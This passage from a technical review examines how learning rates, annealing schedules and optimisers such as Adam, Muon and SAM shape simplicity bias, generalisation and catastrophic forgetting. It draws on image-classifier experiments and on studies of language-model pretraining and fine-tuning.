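Andriushchenko and colleagues found that activations generally became sparser as the learning rate rose, whereas here the concentration on few input features peaked and then fell. The results are compatible, because sparse activations don't imply reliance on few input features. Barsbey and colleagues found that some learning rates were high enough to improve accuracy but too low to make activations sparser, so sparse activations are probably a by-product of the high rate and not the cause of better generalisation.

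Concentrating on one feature can also make a network fragile. If that feature is missing or misleading in new data, a network that also used the other 15 could fall back on them. Shah and colleagues describe this weakness, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that features useful on training data may be spurious on test data. Their result supports a high learning rate only if the network concentrates on features that are also useful on test data.

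### Coarse and fine detail in images

Real photographs have no predefined list of features, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues divided each image into frequency bands. The lowest band contains only the average colour, the next contains broad shapes, the middle band contains finer shapes and edges, and the highest contains the finest detail. They tested the trained networks on images that kept only one band.

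At low rates, the networks scored about equally on all the bands, slightly favouring average colour and broad shapes. Networks that started just above the threshold scored much higher on the middle band, which earlier research had linked to good generalisation. Their score on that band rose further when the rate dropped, but networks with even higher initial rates scored lower on it.

An ordinary ResNet-18 trained with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation behaved similarly and reached about 95% test accuracy with the best initial rates. A simpler convolutional network specialised less. In a vision transformer, the result depended on where the middle band began. Broad shapes appeared to matter most when the band began at frequency 9, but the middle band again mattered most when it began at 5 or 3.

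Filtered images look unlike anything in the training data, which weakens the test. A low score on one band could mean that the network doesn't use that band, or that it uses it only together with others. The pattern across learning rates is still informative, because every network was tested on the same filtered images.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues take this result to suggest that a network trained at a high rate may favour a more complex feature if it predicts the label better. They present this as a disagreement with Li, Wei and Ma and with You and colleagues, who, they write, assumed that high rates prioritise features that are easy to fit and hard to generalise.

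The experiment doesn't quite test the claim it is used to dispute. Li, Wei and Ma describe which pattern a network learns first, while the experiment measures which frequency band the network can use at the end of a training stage. A fine pattern also isn't necessarily hard to fit. A linear classifier can detect narrow stripes in a fixed position by giving positive weights to the light ones and negative weights to the dark ones. A rule based only on an image's average colour can be hard to fit if the class alternates across many narrow ranges of colour.

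### What each study calls simple

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature, which is why earlier experiments used partly artificial images. Definitions of "simple" vary at least as much.

| Study | What counts as simple | Effect of a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Predictions that a linear classifier can explain | Not tested |
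| Shah and colleagues | A boundary with few cuts | A search over rates did not reduce reliance on the simple feature |
| Li, Wei and Ma | A flat boundary | The network learns it first |
| You and colleagues | A pattern with few variants | The network learns it first |
| Barsbey and colleagues | A cue that networks learn easily, such as colour or the parity of a short string | The network relies on it less |
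| Sadrtdinov and colleagues | Low frequencies in an image | The network relies more on middle frequencies, up to a point |
| Marty and colleagues | A rule with a short description | Not tested |

A feature can be simple by one of these definitions and not by another. For example, a rule that checks whether two switches are in different positions has a very short description but isn't linear. The patch in the experiment by Li, Wei and Ma varies little but is hard to fit. It is also a spurious cue, since clean test images lack it. Some spurious cues are therefore hard to fit, and a bias toward flat boundaries can protect a network from them.

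Marty and colleagues built a cue that is complex in another way. They added small watermarks to images of digits, drawn from a set of random patterns that depended on where the image supposedly came from. To use the watermarks, a network has to memorise the whole set. Their theory predicts that with little data a network will use the digit's colour, with more data its shape, and with still more the watermarks as well. A preference for short descriptions is therefore harmful when data is scarce, because it favours colour, but useful when there is more data, because it delays the use of watermarks.

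The results of Li, Wei and Ma do not conflict with those of Barsbey and colleagues once these meanings are separated. In both studies the high-rate network does better when the cue fails, but for nearly opposite reasons. Li, Wei and Ma's network learns the patch late, after it has learned to use the photographs. The colour cue that Barsbey and colleagues studied is easy to fit, so the network learns it early, and examples that contradict the cue later weaken its influence.

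The two explanations make different predictions when a spurious cue is easy to fit and no training example contradicts it. Relying on such a cue never causes a mistake in training, so confident mistakes can't help. Learning order could make matters worse, because the network would learn the cue first and then have little gradient left for anything else. The digits in the stacked images of Shah and colleagues are such a cue, and networks relied on them entirely at an initial rate of 0.05. Nobody has compared different rates on those data.

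Results also conflict on how many features a high rate leads a network to use. In the data of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, the best initial rates concentrated the network on one of 16 equal features. In *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, a high rate made a network learn a weak feature as well as a strong one. The results may differ because the features were equal in one case and unequal in the other. An experiment could check this by gradually strengthening one of the 16.

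*Position* raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur often in their training data, rather than simplicity as such, and that the frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. Shah and colleagues' experiments count against this as a full explanation, because their simple and complex features were equally common and the networks still relied on the simple one.

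## Learning rates and schedules in language-model training

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that are trained with SGD and see each image many times. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, usually seeing most of its text only once, and then fine-tuned. Pretraining also uses a high learning rate and then lowers it, but the benefits may have different causes than in image classifiers.

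### What a single pass changes

In a single pass over the training data, every batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch just before the update is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. A high learning rate therefore has almost no gap between training and test loss to close. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe a similar change for weight decay, which mainly helps generalisation over many epochs but mainly affects stability and convergence in a single epoch.

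Training in a single pass also weakens Li, Wei and Ma's argument. Their low-rate network fails because few examples contain only the broad pattern P, and it can fit those without learning P. If training keeps supplying new examples of that kind, fitting the old ones doesn't help with the new ones, so the network should eventually learn P. The argument could still apply to patterns that stay rare however much text the model is trained on.

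The learning rate means something different in Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its gradients. Multiplying every gradient by ten therefore leaves the step unchanged. Stability depends on the curvature after Adam's rescaling, so the limit of 2/η on sharpness doesn't apply directly. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) says there is no definitive proof that language models follow the edge-of-stability pattern, though some evidence is consistent with it.

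Most schedules begin with a warm-up, during which the rate rises from near zero, so the "large initial rate" is a peak that comes shortly after the start. Developers care about how good the model is after fine-tuning, which the pretraining loss doesn't always predict.

### Pretraining without annealing

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested annealing most directly, in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters using AdamW, raising the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over 1,000 warm-up steps. One schedule kept it there for the remaining 79,000 steps. Six others lowered it to zero or to a tenth of its peak, either along a cosine curve, in a straight line, or only in about the last quarter of training.

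All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Yano and colleagues tried the same range of fine-tuning learning rates for each model and kept the rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The table compares the constant schedule with the best annealed schedule on each measure.

| Measure | 1B, constant | 1B, best annealed | 8B, constant | 8B, best annealed |
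|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss after pretraining | 2.431 | 2.360 | 2.119 | 1.992 |
| Average benchmark score after pretraining | 58.0 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 |
| Average score after fine-tuning | 54.4 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

The constant rate gave the worst pretraining loss at both sizes but the best average score after fine-tuning. The lead is small, especially for the 1B model, and each schedule has only one reported score. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, the best annealed model scored about a point higher than the constant-rate model at both sizes. A 1B model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, about a hundred times the usual compute-optimal amount, still did 0.7 points better without annealing.

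Another experiment added mid-training, a stage of training on selected high-quality data before fine-tuning. Keeping the rate constant through both stages again gave the best average after fine-tuning, by 0.8 points for the 1B model and 1.1 for the 8B model. But the 8B model's lead comes entirely from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The constant-rate model scored 54.7 on it, compared with 34.5 for a model whose rate was annealed during mid-training. Without GSM8K, the annealed model's average is slightly higher, at 43.5 against 43.0.

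Before fine-tuning, these two models scored 52.8 and 53.9 on GSM8K, and both were then fine-tuned at the same very low learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The annealed model therefore seems to have lost much of its mathematical ability, while the other kept it. The scores from before and after fine-tuning aren't strictly comparable, because the first test's prompt included eight worked examples and the second's included one.

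The mid-training runs also show something like the crossing curves. At both sizes, the models that stayed at the high rate throughout pretraining and annealed only during mid-training ended that stage with the lowest loss. The models that had annealed earlier started mid-training at a tenth of the rate, so they may simply have learned less from the new data. This fits the picture of a valley with a river along it, in which a high rate moves the model faster along the river and annealing stops it from bouncing between the valley's sides.

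### Forgetting and overtraining

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Springer and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make it worse, so a better base model can perform worse after fine-tuning. They called this catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues attribute the effect to annealing the learning rate.

One study began by fine-tuning four open models of about 1 billion parameters on dialogue data at several constant learning rates, then tested their general abilities on six other tasks. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher rates had forgotten more, and their internal activations had rotated further from those of their base models.

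The reason is that a larger step moves the model further for each unit of progress. On a quadratic loss with gradient g and curvature S in the direction of the step, one step moves the weights by η|g| and lowers the loss by

η|g|²(1 − ηS/2)

The distance moved per unit of loss reduction is therefore proportional to 1/(1 − ηS/2). This factor is 1.11 when ηS = 0.2 and 2 when ηS = 1, so the higher rate moves the weights 1.8 times as far for the same reduction in loss. Doubling the sharpness has the same effect as doubling the rate. Rofin and colleagues saw both effects in the first 100 steps of fine-tuning a real model. As the step length increased, the activations rotated roughly in proportion, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Later checkpoints, which were sharper, behaved as if the rate were higher.

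They reproduced the forgetting in a diagonal linear network that started with weights on "pretrained" features and then learned a task that needed a partly different set. The network kept most of the old features when trained with small steps, but with large steps it lost many of those the new task didn't need. Large steps shrink the influence of the starting weights in these networks, as Even and colleagues had shown. That can help when the starting weights are random, but it does harm when they hold what the model learned in pretraining. A low fine-tuning rate also reduced leakage of private text in experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues.

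Rofin and colleagues measured sharpness across the pretraining of five language models. Computing the Hessian takes too much computation at this scale, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. Sharpness rose as the learning rate fell. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, which held the learning rate constant before annealing, sharpness stayed flat and then rose steeply once annealing began. In SmolLM3, forgetting jumped at the same point.

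How much a model forgets when fine-tuned seems to depend on the amount of pretraining as well as on how far the learning rate falls. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained separate 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens, each with a cosine schedule. Models trained on more tokens were sharper in the direction of fine-tuning and forgot more. Longer schedules also spend more steps at low rates, so annealing may explain part of this effect, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

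### Higher peaks and shorter annealing

A model that learns more from new data may also forget more of its pretraining data, so Watts and colleagues measured both. They fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates and recorded its loss on the new data and on the original pretraining data. One base model is better than another if it forgets less at the same loss on the new data.

For 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on computer code, higher peak learning rates consistently gave a better balance, even beyond the peak that was best for pretraining loss. The damage from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, also kept falling up to the highest peak tested, 3 × 10⁻³, which was ten times the best rate for the base model.

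They also varied the length of annealing, always lowering the rate to a tenth of its peak. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. Yano and colleagues' constant schedule has no annealing at all, though the two studies measured different things at very different scales.

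Even among models trained with the same learning rate, the one with the lowest pretraining loss can do worse after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues varied weight decay in models of up to 4 billion parameters. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. They suggest that more linearly separable representations, more regular attention matrices and less overfitting may explain the improvement, so sharpness isn't the only candidate explanation for why some base models adapt better.

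### Is sharpness the cause?

For forgetting, there is a more direct argument for flatness than there is for generalisation. Fine-tuning moves the weights by some displacement Δ. If the pretraining loss has almost no slope at the starting point, it rises by about

½ΔᵀHΔ = ½|Δ|²κ

where H is the Hessian and κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. For the same displacement, half the curvature means half the forgetting.

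Watts and colleagues checked this formula on their 60-million-parameter models and found that it usually overestimated the damage. The error grew with more pretraining and with higher fine-tuning learning rates, so the formula works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. Higher peak learning rates did reduce κ, but κ depends on the weights each model reaches in fine-tuning as well as on the base model.

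The evidence from annealed schedules is mostly correlational. Among Yano and colleagues' 1B models, annealing raised the trace of the Hessian two- to threefold, and a higher trace correlated with lower scores after fine-tuning (r = −0.709). This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only seven schedules. Rofin and colleagues say they "technically cannot claim causality" between annealing and sharpness. Their comparisons use checkpoints from existing training runs, where later checkpoints have also seen more data.

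Watts and colleagues ran a better test by changing sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which takes a small step that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. After pretraining on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the AdamW model, at the same fine-tuning loss. SAM's advantage remained when they compared base models with equal pretraining loss, so slower pretraining can't explain it.

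One version of the experiment nearly separates the effect of sharpness from that of the learning rate. Two models followed the same learning-rate schedule, but the one that switched to SAM when annealing began forgot less. This suggests that a low learning rate does harm at least partly by allowing more sharpness, although SAM could have other effects too.

The result only partly held at a larger scale. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and mid-trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or AdamW. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and by 35% on an instruction dataset. The paper's conclusion reports no improvement on MusicPile, a music dataset, although its results section describes gains on all four datasets. A lack of improvement on MusicPile would suggest that sharpness isn't the only factor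 in forgetting.

The two groups also use "adaptable" in different ways. Yano and colleagues think flatter models adapt better because their performance stays stable as the weights change. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as more plastic, meaning they learn the new task and forget the old one more quickly. Both can be true if a good score after fine-tuning depends mainly on what the model keeps.

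### Has anyone tested learning order?

None of this shows that a high learning rate makes a language model learn coarse patterns first. The learning rate could affect whether pretraining ends in a sharper or flatter region of the loss surface without changing the order in which the model learns.

Language models seem to have a fairly stable learning order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that skills emerge in a similar order across models, with simpler skills appearing before the more complex ones that build on them. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models passed through the same broad phases but spent different amounts of time in each.

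Neither result comes from varying the learning rate, and the pretraining studies above that did vary it did not track the order in which skills appeared. One could test whether the learning rate affects this order by training the same model on the same text at several peak rates and recording when each skill emerges. The test would have to compare the runs at equal loss as well as at equal steps, because a higher rate can speed up or slow down the learning of all skills at once.

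### Adam and the simple feature

The optimiser can change which features a network learns even when the learning-rate schedule doesn't. If one weight's gradient is 1 and another's is 0.01, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far. Adam without its running averages moves both by the same amount because it uses only the sign of each gradient. This gives a weak feature a better chance of being learned alongside a strong one.

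*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choice of optimizer can change which boundary a two-layer ReLU network learns between two classes. One class forms a single cloud of points and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. Under a simplified loss, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps produces a straight boundary that uses only one coordinate, while the sign-based version of Adam produces a bent one that uses both.

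They also trained networks on images of digits with a coloured patch that indicated the class, then swapped the colours at test time. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. On photographs of cars and trucks joined to digits that matched the label 95% of the time, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Adam also did better on two text datasets. These were all classification tasks, so the results don't establish how Adam affects pretraining. SGD's results may also depend heavily on its learning rate, since Barsbey and colleagues found that higher rates reduced reliance on the same kind of cue.

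### Muon and the return of sequential learning

Muon is a newer optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other models. It treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a combination of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and makes all the non-zero strengths equal before taking a step. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that this speeds up training but loses simplicity bias, because the network learns its features all at once instead of one by one.

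Linear networks with two layers show the difference exactly. Let λ be the strength of a feature in the data and θ the amount of it that the network has learned. Under idealised conditions, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give these equations for infinitesimal steps:

- Gradient descent: dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)
- Full-batch Muon: dθ/dt = √θ, until θ reaches λ
- Muon with strong gradient noise: dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ), on average

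The table gives the time each method takes to learn half of a strong feature (λ = 4) and half of a weak one (λ = 1), starting from θ = 0.001. The units of time differ between methods, so times can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Strong feature | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Full-batch Muon | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Muon with strong noise | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Full-batch Muon increases both features at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker one first. Noise restores the usual order by making the average step depend on the size of the gradient again. Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both have sign +1. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 often flips the sign, which lowers its average to 0.08 for the first gradient and 0.16 for the second, so doubling the gradient roughly doubles the average step.

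Gradient noise may affect learning order in more than one way. In Li, Wei and Ma's proof, it keeps the network from learning a finely tuned pattern, whereas in Muon it lets strong features grow faster than weak ones. The Muon theory concerns noise from small batches, not a high learning rate.

There is little evidence from language models. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 162-million-parameter model with three batch sizes on the same number of tokens, and measured the effective rank of its weights, which is roughly the number of directions they use. Quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by 0.6%. When they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the increase was only 0.3%, so a higher rate may have made the weights slightly simpler. Both figures describe the finished model, so they don't show what it learned first. Larger batches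 also meant fewer training steps, which could affect the rank.

Noise doesn't always remove the difference between Muon and SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network with small batches on images of digits in which a single pixel also gave away the label. Muon began to use the pixel earlier, while SGD relied mainly on the digit for much longer. This seems to contradict the advantage that Vasudeva and colleagues found for Adam, but which optimizer did better depended on the pixel's brightness. SGD favoured the stronger feature. This was the digit when the pixel was faint, and SGD then did better on digits without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature.

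Learning features together can also prevent a network from learning what they have in common. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. The training sequences moved forward by one, two or three places or backward by one or three. The model trained with SGD handled backward steps of two almost as well as forward steps of two, though its training data contained no backward steps of two. The one trained with Muon did poorly on the backward steps of two. They acknowledge that their experiments don't settle how Muon behaves at larger scale.
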